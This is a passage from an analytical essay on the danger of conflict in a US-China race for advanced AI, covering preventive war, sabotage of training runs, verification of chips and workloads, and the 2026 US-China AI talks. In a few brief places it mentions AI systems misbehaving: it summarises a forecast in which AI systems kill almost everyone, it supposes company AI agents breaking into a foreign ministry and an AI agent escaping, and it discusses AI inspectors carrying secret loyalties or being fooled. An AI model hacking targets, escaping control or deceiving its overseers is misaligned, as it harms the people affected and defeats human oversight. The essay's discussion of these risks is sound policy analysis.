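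The danger of escalation is greater if the armed forces depend on the same systems as the AI company. By 2025 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each had a US defence contract worth up to $200 million. James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist, warned in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018) that an attack on satellites used for both conventional and nuclear operations could look like preparation for nuclear war. An attack on a datacentre that helps to run military operations could cause a similar misunderstanding, even if the attacker only wanted to delay the company's next model.

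Generous and colleagues add that governments haven't said which attacks on AI they would treat as acts of war, or whether AI companies and scientists would be lawful targets in a war. They also fear that AI-assisted operations below the threshold of war could turn a minor crisis into a major one without the steps in between. This would undermine MAIM's escalation ladder, which assumes that each side recognises the steps.

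### Why a rising state's promises may not help

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why governments fight when war is wasteful. Suppose two states are dividing territory worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 20 from the fighting itself. Each therefore expects 50 − 20 = 30 from war, so both would do better with any division that gives each more than 30.

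States might still fight if each has secret information about its strength and a reason to exaggerate that strength, or if they are fighting over something they can't divide. Fearon's other explanation is the commitment problem. A rising state can offer generous terms today, but it can't guarantee that it will keep them, because once it is stronger it can demand more and no higher authority will stop it. The declining state may therefore prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

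In a simplified example, two states share a prize worth 1 in each of ten rounds. The declining state has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war now, and the winner would keep the whole prize in every round. If fighting reduces the declining state's total by 2, attacking is worth 10 × 0.6 − 2 = 4. If it waits, its chance of winning falls to *p* from the second round on, and it then gets a share *p* of each prize. Even if the rising state gives up the entire first prize to keep the peace, waiting is worth at most 1 + 9*p*.

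| Later chance of winning (*p*) | Value of waiting | Better choice if war costs 2 | Better choice if war costs 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5 | Wait | Wait |
| 20% | 2.8 | Attack | Wait |
| 0% | 1 | Attack | Wait |

If war reduces the state's payoff by 2, the state attacks when it expects its chance of winning to fall below a third. If war reduces the payoff by 7, attacking is worth −1, so the state waits even if it will later be helpless. The threat of nuclear retaliation can deter an attack in this way, provided the state believes it would survive its rival's dominance.

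In the middle row, an equal split in every round would avoid the war. The declining state would get 5 instead of 4. The rising state would also get 5, whereas war would give it a 40 per cent chance of winning the whole prize, or 4 on average before subtracting its losses from the war. But from the second round on, the rising state could take 80 per cent, so the declining state has little reason to believe a promise to take only half.

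*Demonstrating Restraint* applies this problem to a United States that is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Breaking a promise normally damages a government's reputation, but the damage might seem trivial to a government that could dominate every rival. An aggressive government could therefore make the promise, wait until it had the advantage, and break it. Even a sincere promise might not last, because elections bring in new leaders and power may change the existing ones.

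But a rival that doubts AI can give anyone such an advantage, or that expects to catch up later, might not need complete reassurance. An American promise would only have to make domination seem less likely, or last until the rival caught up. The Cold War offers some precedent for this kind of restraint, since the United States at times arranged its nuclear forces to make war less likely, even though doing so somewhat reduced its ability to win one.

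### When a state might strike first

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) ask when the development of AGI might lead to preventive war. A later RAND version has four variables, which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes in his newsletter (*Import AI 430*, 2025).

The risk of escalation depends partly on how much leaders expect AGI to shift the balance of power. It is greatest if they expect explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be quick and the first country's lead to last. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a country that falls behind has time to catch up and less reason to fight.

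Two other variables are how effective an attack would be and how severe the consequences would be, from lost trade to nuclear war. The last variable is how inevitable conflict seems. A government that expects its rival to attack later, or to make extreme demands once the rival is stronger, has less to lose by fighting now.

Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. Their revised paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both conclusions after considering three scenarios.

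A country that already has AGI may be more likely to attack a rival that is still trying to build it, which is nearly the reverse of the usual fear that the country that is behind will attack the leader. A likely reason is that a country with AGI knows what it can do and may have new weapons that make an attack easier, while a country that is behind would have to risk war over something nobody has built yet. If this is right, and the United States builds AGI first, Chinese projects might be in more danger than American ones.

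The early nuclear age suggests that such attacks are rare. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet programme. In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered striking China's nuclear sites and sounded out Moscow about cooperating, but President Lyndon Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack. China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

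RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* notes that uncertainty might strengthen the pressure to act, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger they can't measure. In Perry World House's essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, in which governments are more likely to miscalculate. She suggests that faster development could therefore make the rivalry more stable. But faster development would also shift power more suddenly, which makes an attack more likely in Burdette and Demelash's framework. Kreps's argument is stronger if faster development reduces uncertainty before it creates a large gap in power.

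### What happened after Osirak

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that was not yet operating. Israel said Iraq would have used the reactor to make plutonium for nuclear weapons. Iraq never rebuilt it, so the attack closed that route to a bomb.

The attack on the Osirak reactor may also have made Iraq more determined to build a bomb. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who studied Iraqi sources, argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to build one without having firmly decided to do so. French technicians and international inspectors would also have made it hard to misuse the reactor. After the attack, Saddam Hussein started a secret programme to enrich uranium, with more staff and money than before. Inspectors discovered its full extent only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. By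 then, Iraq may have been within a few years of a bomb.

Defenders of Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor say that Iraq might otherwise have had a bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. That depends on whether Iraq could have made plutonium in the reactor despite inspections. The attack may have delayed an Iraqi bomb by several years and also made Iraq more determined to build one.

Other attacks had different results. Israel destroyed a secret Syrian reactor in 2007, and there is no public sign that Syria rebuilt its programme. Estimates of how long the American and Israeli strikes of June 2025 delayed Iran's nuclear programme ranged from a few months to about two years. After the strikes, Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who then couldn't verify where its most highly enriched uranium was.

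The length of the delay is crucial to a government deciding whether to attack. In the ten-prize example, the declining state loses 0.4 in each round after its chances fall from 60 to 20 per cent. A strike in which it loses 2 and only postpones the fall is therefore worthwhile only if the delay lasts more than five rounds.

An attack on an AI project would probably gain less time than the attack on Osirak did. Iraq depended on France for its reactor, whereas the United States and China have many datacentres and could move some of their research to small secret sites.

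A covert attack could make the victim more determined to build advanced AI. If Kyle Chan is right that Chinese policymakers are more interested in practical uses of AI than in AGI, an American attack might persuade them that AGI was worth any sacrifice. It would also give them a reason to hide their work, which would make their next project harder to monitor.

### Why hacking has rarely led to war

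States have been hacking each other for decades without going to war over it. Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen, in a 2019 paper for the Cato Institute, counted 272 documented cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016 and found that they rarely escalated. Even in eastern Ukraine, where Russia and Ukraine were fighting on the ground, Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov (2019) found little sign that more than 1,800 cyberattacks had affected the level of violence.

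The few known military attacks on hackers took place in existing conflicts. In May 2019, during an exchange of rockets and air strikes with Hamas, Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed the group's hackers.

Hacking has probably stayed below the threshold of war because victims can repair most of the damage and few people die. Secrecy also helps prevent escalation. In *Secret Wars* (2018), the political scientist Austin Carson argues that rivals sometimes cooperate in hiding what they do to each other. If the public doesn't know about an attack, leaders are under less pressure to retaliate, and each side can see that the other wants to keep the conflict limited.

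In Carson's best-known case, Soviet pilots secretly flew against American aircraft during the Korean War, in planes with Chinese or North Korean markings. American intelligence heard them speaking Russian on the radio, but Washington kept quiet because it feared that the American public would demand a wider war. Israel's silence after it destroyed the Syrian reactor in 2007 also helped avoid escalation. Syria said the building had been an unused military site, and did not retaliate.

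Governments might find it harder to keep attacks on AI companies quiet. A listed company may have to tell investors about a serious intrusion, and private security firms publish what they find. Hugging Face announced the July attack three days after it ended. Once an attack is public, a president may have to respond even if he would rather not.

Staying silent about an attack also has risks. Carson's cases involve governments that recognised what the other side was doing. A state that doesn't know it was sabotaged can't choose restraint. If it later learns that it lost the race because of a hidden attack, it may trust its rival even less than it would have after an open attack.

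### What wargames and surveys found

Jacquelyn Schneider, who studies technology and conflict, examined official American wargames held between 2011 and 2016. Players hesitated to launch cyberattacks before conventional fighting had begun and rarely responded to cyberattacks with force.

Survey evidence supports the same conclusion. In an experiment published in 2019, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked Americans how the United States should respond to various attacks. People were less willing to retaliate with force when hackers caused the damage than when bombs caused the same damage. The public doesn't make these decisions, but its attitudes affect how much pressure leaders feel.

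In a later study, Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran a wargame with 580 players about a crisis between two nuclear powers. In some versions, players had a secret way to hack the rival's nuclear command system, or knew that their own system might be vulnerable. Trust in the secret hack encouraged players to attack the rival's nuclear forces, but fear about their own vulnerability did not make them rush to use nuclear weapons. A government that thought it had secretly disabled a rival's AI or means of retaliation might become similarly overconfident.

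None of these studies tested a race for AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) comes closer. It describes Two Moonshots, an exercise that RAND ran six times. Participants playing advisers to the US president learned that China had approved a $200 billion programme to develop AGI within 12 months. Later in the exercise, an American company claimed to have reached AGI and asked for government support.

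Participants who thought the first country to get AGI would gain an advantage favoured more aggressive responses, even if this meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China. The exercise suggests that two officials reading the same intelligence could give opposite advice, depending on what they believe about AGI. It doesn't show that anyone would start a war, and participants may have held their views on AGI and safety before it began.

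States might show less restraint in an AI race than they have after past cyberattacks, most of which took place in rivalries that governments expected to continue. A state could absorb a theft or a blackout and respond later. If leaders thought that the next few months would decide which state dominated the other, waiting would no longer seem safe. Past cyberattacks are therefore good evidence about ordinary spying and disruption, but much weaker evidence about a crisis in which one side thinks its survival is at stake. Even in such a crisis, nuclear weapons would make open war extremely dangerous, and a government would have to be confident in an uncertain forecast to take that risk.

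### The scenario in "AI 2027"

*AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story with fictional companies, describes how such a crisis might develop. Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published it in April 2025. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that it predicts a race between the United States and China but does not endorse one.

By early 2027 in the story, an American company called OpenBrain has a model that greatly speeds up the company's research. China, which is short of chips, has grouped its leading developers around a company called DeepCent and put much of their computing power in a heavily guarded zone beside a nuclear power station. In February, Chinese spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's model. An AI system that monitors OpenBrain's network detects the transfer, and the company tells the White House.

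The president responds by ordering cyberattacks on DeepCent. They do little immediate damage because China has disconnected the computers in the guarded zone from outside networks. Both countries then move military forces around Taiwan to show they are serious.

OpenBrain's next models do most of its research, and its lead grows. By the summer, American officials are discussing what to do if AI undermines nuclear deterrence, and are planning possible strikes on Chinese datacentres in case China catches up. Chinese leaders consider another theft, as well as military action against Taiwan, where most of the advanced chips come from. The story has two endings. In one, the United States keeps racing and AI systems eventually kill almost everyone. In the other, OpenBrain slows down to make its AI safer, and the two countries later reach an agreement.

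Several of the dangers discussed above appear in the story. The theft leads to sabotage, even though stealing the weights damaged nothing. When the sabotage fails, the two countries turn to military threats outside AI. Each side also fears it will soon be too weak to resist the other. But the authors chose each step, so the story is not evidence that a real theft would lead to the same result.

The step from theft to sabotage is the easiest to question. Governments have usually answered the theft of secrets with indictments, sanctions or expulsions. To order sabotage instead, a president would have to believe that the stolen model could decide the race. The failure of the cyberattacks is more plausible, since a company that had just stolen a rival's model would expect an attack. A president who had already threatened retaliation would then have to accept the failure or try something more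 forceful.

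## Security, inspection and agreements between rivals

An AI company can guard against spies and saboteurs by securing its model weights, limiting staff access and monitoring its networks. But the same measures stop a rival government from seeing what the company is building, and researchers disagree about whether that makes conflict more or less likely. Inspections could give the rival this information, but what the inspectors learn could also help an attacker.

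### How secure an AI project should be

Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) want some security. As Mazarr describes it, the strategy of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also aims to prevent the uncontrolled spread of AI capabilities, partly for fear of terrorists. A company can't prevent that spread if any criminal gang can copy its weights, but MAIM fails if the company's security also keeps out a rival superpower.

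On this view, very strong security is dangerous. If a company cuts its training run off from outside networks, a rival state may have to choose between a missile strike and doing nothing. The rival would also have a reason to act before the company finished the new defences.

Staying vulnerable on purpose has a Cold War precedent. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against ballistic missiles, partly because a country that could stop incoming missiles might feel safe enough to attack. But the treaty let both sides protect their means of retaliation, for example by hiding missiles in submarines. Under MAIM, the projects each side most wants to protect would be left exposed.

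Preventing theft is the main reason for stronger security. A leading company that expects a rival to copy its weights gains little by slowing down to test its model, since it may lose its lead anyway. If its weights are safe, it can use part of that lead for testing. Strong security also makes spying less rewarding, so rivals have less reason to break in and their targets have fewer intrusions to misinterpret.

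A company cannot leave a weakness that only one government can exploit, because a gap that lets China slow an American training run could also let in Russia, North Korea or a criminal gang. A company with good records of who accessed its systems can also find out sooner whether a failed run was an accident, which makes a mistaken accusation less likely.

A company can protect its AI project without hiding its progress. It could keep its weights on an isolated network, as RAND's highest security level requires, and still publish how many chips it has and how its unreleased models score on tests. A rival would then know roughly how far the project had got but would find the weights hard to steal or corrupt. This would help a government that wants reassurance but would not satisfy one that wants to be able to stop the project.

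### What inspectors learn

Rivals seldom agree to limit their weapons, although both would save money by doing so. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this is because inspections have to reveal enough to catch cheating, but the same information may help the other side in a war. An agreement is possible only if some level of inspection is both thorough enough to deter cheating and limited enough to be safe, and often no such level exists.

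One of their cases is Iraq, which had to accept United Nations weapons inspectors after it lost the Gulf War in 1991. Iraq repeatedly obstructed them. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days, and American newspapers soon reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to listen in on Iraqi security services. Saddam Hussein therefore had a reason to fear inspectors even where he had no weapons to hide.

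Suppose an agreement limits training at 20 declared datacentres, and a country that cheats does so at one of them. Inspectors who visit three random sites each round have a 15 per cent chance of finding the violation, which is above the 11 per cent that deters cheating in the most favourable case of the repeated game. After ten rounds they will have seen about 16 of the sites. Their chance of catching the next violation will still be 15 per cent, but their government will have a nearly complete set of site plans. If the race neared its end and only certain detection would deter cheating, they would have to visit all 20 sites every round.

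A datacentre's location is the least sensitive thing inspectors would learn, since satellite images and planning records already show where the largest ones are. Inspectors would also learn which building holds the next model, when its training run will finish, and how the power and cooling systems connect. A saboteur would want to know all of this, especially the finish date, because damage late in a run sets the victim back most.

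Nuclear inspections have partly solved this problem by limiting what inspectors can see. Under New START, a US-Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, each side could cover its warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

AI inspections could also use delay. A company could give inspectors a digital fingerprint of each week's training records immediately and the records themselves six months later. Any change to the records would alter the fingerprint, so inspectors could tell if the company had rewritten them. With the original payoffs in the repeated game, cheating isn't worthwhile if the other side discovers it within 18 months, so a six-month delay would be tolerable. But six months is most of the gap between American and Chinese models, and a government that feared a sudden breakthrough would not want to wait that long.

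Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in Perry World House's essay collection, are pessimistic about inspecting AI itself. Military and civilian AI are so alike and so closely mixed that monitoring either would expose a country's economic secrets as well as its military ones. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel with common standards, such as watermarks or separate hardware, to make military systems recognisable. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep access to markets. The standards could reassure a rival about weapons, but they would not identify a model that automates AI research, which could be dangerous without any military use.

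### Checking chips, workloads and code

Researchers have proposed three main ways to check compliance. The simplest is to locate chips by timing their replies to a trusted server. A reply that takes two thousandths of a second means the chip is within 300 kilometres of the server. Ordinary network delays make the estimate less precise, so the method can identify the country a chip is in more reliably than the building.

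Checking the location of chips is the method closest to routine use. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to install. But a government that wants to deceive is harder to check on than a willing customer, and the dispute over Nvidia's H20 chip suggests that Beijing would object to American location software. Chinese-made chips would need a version that Washington trusted.

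Workload checks are meant to show what the chips are computing. In a 2023 design by the researcher Yonadav Shavit, each chip occasionally stores a fingerprint of the weights it is working on, and the company keeps a record of every declared training run. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips and repeat short stretches of the declared training to see whether the fingerprints match.

Inspectors can catch a large violation by examining a small random sample of chips. If a secret run uses 1,000 of a company's 100,000 chips, examining 300 gives a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If the run uses only 100 chips, the chance falls to 26 per cent. Inspectors also have to allow for the small differences that normally appear when training is repeated, which a cheat might exploit. Researchers have tried parts of this approach on small models, but nobody has publicly demonstrated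 it in one of the largest working datacentres.

Inspectors could also restrict training by limiting the connections between groups of chips, because training normally requires much more communication than answering customers does. This limit is becoming less reliable because some training methods exchange data only occasionally, and because a model in reinforcement learning spends much of its time producing answers, which looks similar to serving customers.

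Hendrycks and colleagues suggest having AI systems carry out inspections. An AI system would read a project's code and records inside a sealed computer and report only whether the project had broken the rules. Because a one-word answer wouldn't reveal the project's training methods, this could greatly reduce the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe.

But both governments would have to trust the inspecting model. Either might suspect the other of giving it a secret loyalty, and current tests often fail to find one. Each could supply its own model and let the other examine it beforehand, but a government that knew exactly how the model worked might learn how to fool it. This is the least mature of the three ideas, and no rival states are known to have tried it.

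This table compares what the methods could detect if they worked as intended.

| Form of cheating | Chip location | Workload checks | AI inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training at an undeclared datacentre | Only if its chips have the function | No | Only if declared sites' records mention it |
| Secret training at a declared datacentre | No | Yes, if it uses enough chips | Yes |
| Secret research into better methods | No | Rarely | Perhaps |
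| Preparing to remove restrictions on chips | No | No | Perhaps |
| Spying on or sabotaging the rival | No | No | No |

The last row matters most for covert operations. An intelligence agency doesn't need to use its own country's declared datacentres to attack foreign companies, so a state could pass every inspection while corrupting its rival's training data. The rival would have only its own security and spies to protect it.

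In a 2025 RAND study, Mauricio Baker and colleagues concluded that states could eventually verify limits on AI by combining several independent methods, including whistleblowers, but that much of the technology did not yet exist or had not been seriously tested. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* still recommends that governments speed up the development of verification technology.

Some of that work would also improve security. The specialists in Gekker and colleagues' study ranked confidential computing, which protects weights and data while a chip is using them, fourth among the field's priorities. The same hardware can issue a signed statement identifying the program it is running, the kind of evidence an inspector needs.

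### Penalties, pledges and resilience

States can also try to prevent attacks without first agreeing on inspections. In Perry World House's collection, Karl Mueller groups such strategies by whether they make an attack likely to fail, threaten to punish it, or reward a rival for not attacking.

Under a policy of declared penalties, the government announces in advance that stealing weights or sabotaging a training run will bring specific punishments, such as sanctions or the loss of access to chips. The specialists consulted by Gekker and colleagues made a clear policy of deterrence their top priority. Such a policy would reduce uncertainty about whether Washington sees an attack on a private laboratory as a crime or as an attack on the country.

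Mueller points out that punishment is hard to threaten when an attacker can hide. Suppose a sabotage operation is worth 10 to a state, and the victim has a 9 per cent chance of both noticing it and proving who was responsible. The attacker's loss from the penalty would have to be more than 111 to outweigh the gain. The attacker might not believe such a large threat over one spoiled training run. Better detection would allow a smaller, more credible penalty. Sharing intelligence and incident reports between companies and the government, which was the specialists' second priority, would help with detection.

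A rival would also expect a government that declared penalties to hold itself to the same rules. The United States could hardly call the theft of AI secrets intolerable while its own agencies broke into Chinese laboratories, and China already accuses it of stealing technology.

Mazarr, who expects AI to advance gradually, thinks the more pressing threats will be accidents and misuse by terrorists or criminals. Attacks on a rival's laboratories would not address these threats. His alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, begins with formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI progress. He adds better intelligence, continued investment to avoid falling far behind, and above all resilience, including spare datacentres and a population prepared for disruption.

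He concedes that promises alone would not overcome the two countries' mistrust, but rivals have made a similar promise before. In 1988, India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. They have exchanged lists of those facilities and their locations every January since 1992, though neither side can be sure that the other's list is complete. The practice survived their fighting in May 2025. However, a promise not to bomb a building is easier to monitor than one not to hack it, and India and Pakistan were not trying to stop each other from gaining a decisive lead.

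Parts of Mazarr's plan work against each other if both countries follow it. He wants the United States to hide and disperse its AI sites, and also to learn as much as possible about China's. If China hides its sites too, American intelligence will have to search harder, and the methods it uses may look like preparation for sabotage. Hardening sites and building spare capacity would serve his purpose and cause less of this problem.

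The Rideout strategy, published by RAND in April 2026, is meant to get the United States through the transition to AGI without a disaster, whoever is ahead, and not to win the race or slow it down. Frelinger and Mueller, who proposed it, want the United States to make its AI industry better able to survive attacks and to develop counters to a rival's AI-enabled weapons as they appear.

A state that expects to survive its rival's lead has less reason to start a war to prevent it. In the ten-prize example, a declining state attacks if it expects its later chance of winning to be 20 per cent. If preparations raised that chance to 40 per cent, it would do better to wait. The United States can also carry out the strategy without relying on China's word, which makes it easier to begin than Mazarr's pledges. China might still see American countermeasures as preparation for an attack, since a country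 that is harder to hurt can take more risks. Resilience also does little against theft, because a company that keeps backup copies of its weights has to guard every one.

### How a leading state could show restraint

If the United States pulled far ahead, its rivals would care less about whether it could survive an attack than about how it intended to use its power. *Demonstrating Restraint* considers how the United States could credibly promise not to "trample" other countries, meaning to threaten their survival.

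States usually make a promise credible by exposing themselves to punishment if they break it. A president could make the promise in public, so that voters and allies would hold the government to it. But voters may not mind a president breaking his word to a foreign adversary, and other countries have few ways to punish a state that dominates them all.

*Demonstrating Restraint* therefore also discusses foreclosure guarantees, which are steps that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to trample its rivals. These would solve the problem of changing intentions, because a future president couldn't undo them, but they are hard to find. One measure the paper lists is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that shape a model's behaviour. However, a rival would struggle to check that the model followed those rules, and the United States could retrain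 it.

An imperfect promise can still be useful, because complete reassurance may not be necessary to prevent an attack. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 per cent chance that the United States will get one if so, and a 40 per cent chance that it would then use that advantage to destroy their rule. The overall danger is 10 per cent. If they would risk a preventive attack only above 8 per cent, a measure that lowered the 40 per cent figure to 30 would be enough, because the overall danger would fall to 7.5 per cent. Real leaders are unlikely to have such precise thresholds.

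Such restraint would be in America's own interest, since it would lower the risk of a war that would do great harm even to the winner. But it would cover only how the United States used a lead, so China still would not know whether American agencies were sabotaging Chinese projects to keep that lead.

### The US-China talks of 2026

Washington and Beijing have so far agreed to something much more modest. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* reports that after President Trump met President Xi in Beijing in May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would discuss a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state groups. The proposal recommends a simple but formal system for notifying each other of AI incidents, which it describes as achievable.

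In July, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) also argued for modest aims in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. They wanted technical experts to share ways of reducing dangers both countries face, such as cyberattacks and unreliable systems, and to leave export controls out of the talks. They noted that a 2024 meeting in Geneva had stalled.

Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the first round of the US-China AI dialogue took place in September as part of trade negotiations in the United States. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. The two governments announced the results on 25 and 26 September, after Trump and Xi met in Washington.

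The American and Chinese statements, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes, are nearly identical except for the names they use. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", using Trump's preferred term for all AI. China's State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". The White House said the leaders had agreed on the American term, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported, but Chinese statements kept using "AI". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two countries would also speed up work on military crisis communications.

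Two days later, China's foreign ministry said it hoped to continue the dialogue but wanted the United Nations to remain the main forum for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *Китай рассчитывает поддерживать коммуникацию с США через межправительственный диалог по ИИ* (2026). In a November speech on the American aims, Bessent said the channel would let either side promptly warn the other of a serious incident and that he expected the two to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

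A warning channel would be most useful after an accident like the July attack on Hugging Face. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese ministry, Washington could warn Beijing before it discovered the break-in. But the published wording doesn't define what counts as an incident. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether a stolen model would count, and who would answer at each end. Officials may also refuse to answer, as China's defence minister did in February 2023 when his US counterpart called after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

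Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Bessent told CNBC the two leaders had agreed people should always take part in military decisions made with AI, but that no written statement included this. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives a broader and vaguer Chinese version, in which Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had issued its new rule on remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries had objected.

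The two governments scheduled another round of the dialogue for 27 November, 聯合新聞網 reported. The leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Kyle Chan, now at the Brookings Institution, told the newspaper that an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

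### What became of the 2015 promise

The September statements came exactly 11 years after a more ambitious agreement. On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised not to support online theft of trade secrets for commercial gain. They also set up regular ministerial talks and a hotline. Washington had been preparing sanctions over Chinese hacking, which gave Beijing a strong reason to agree.

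The promise had no inspectors, but private security firms could watch for violations. The American firm FireEye tracked 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. The successful intrusions it detected from these groups fell from about 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than ten by the spring of 2016. The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, so compliance cannot explain all of it. FireEye suggested other causes, including Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces and earlier American indictments. The hackers may also have become harder to detect.

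Other evidence suggests some theft continued throughout. CrowdStrike reported attempts to break into American technology and drug companies starting the day after the announcement. In December 2018 US prosecutors charged two Chinese men with stealing business secrets from companies in at least a dozen countries, and said the men had worked with China's Ministry of State Security. China denied the charges and said it had kept its word.

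The 2015 agreement, together with the threat of sanctions, most likely reduced commercial hacking for a time or helped keep it low, and the effect wore off as relations worsened. A firmer conclusion is difficult because the promise depended on the hackers' motive. It allowed a state to steal a chip design for its army but not for a company, and the same file could serve both. A stolen AI model would raise the same difficulty, so the 2015 wording would probably not prohibit a state from taking one for national security.

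The 2026 channel requires less of both governments. They promised to talk and to warn each other, but not to stop theft or sabotage, so a secret operation would not break the agreement. Each can still learn something from how the other uses the channel. For example, if American intelligence already knew that a Chinese AI agent had escaped, Washington could see whether Beijing reported it.
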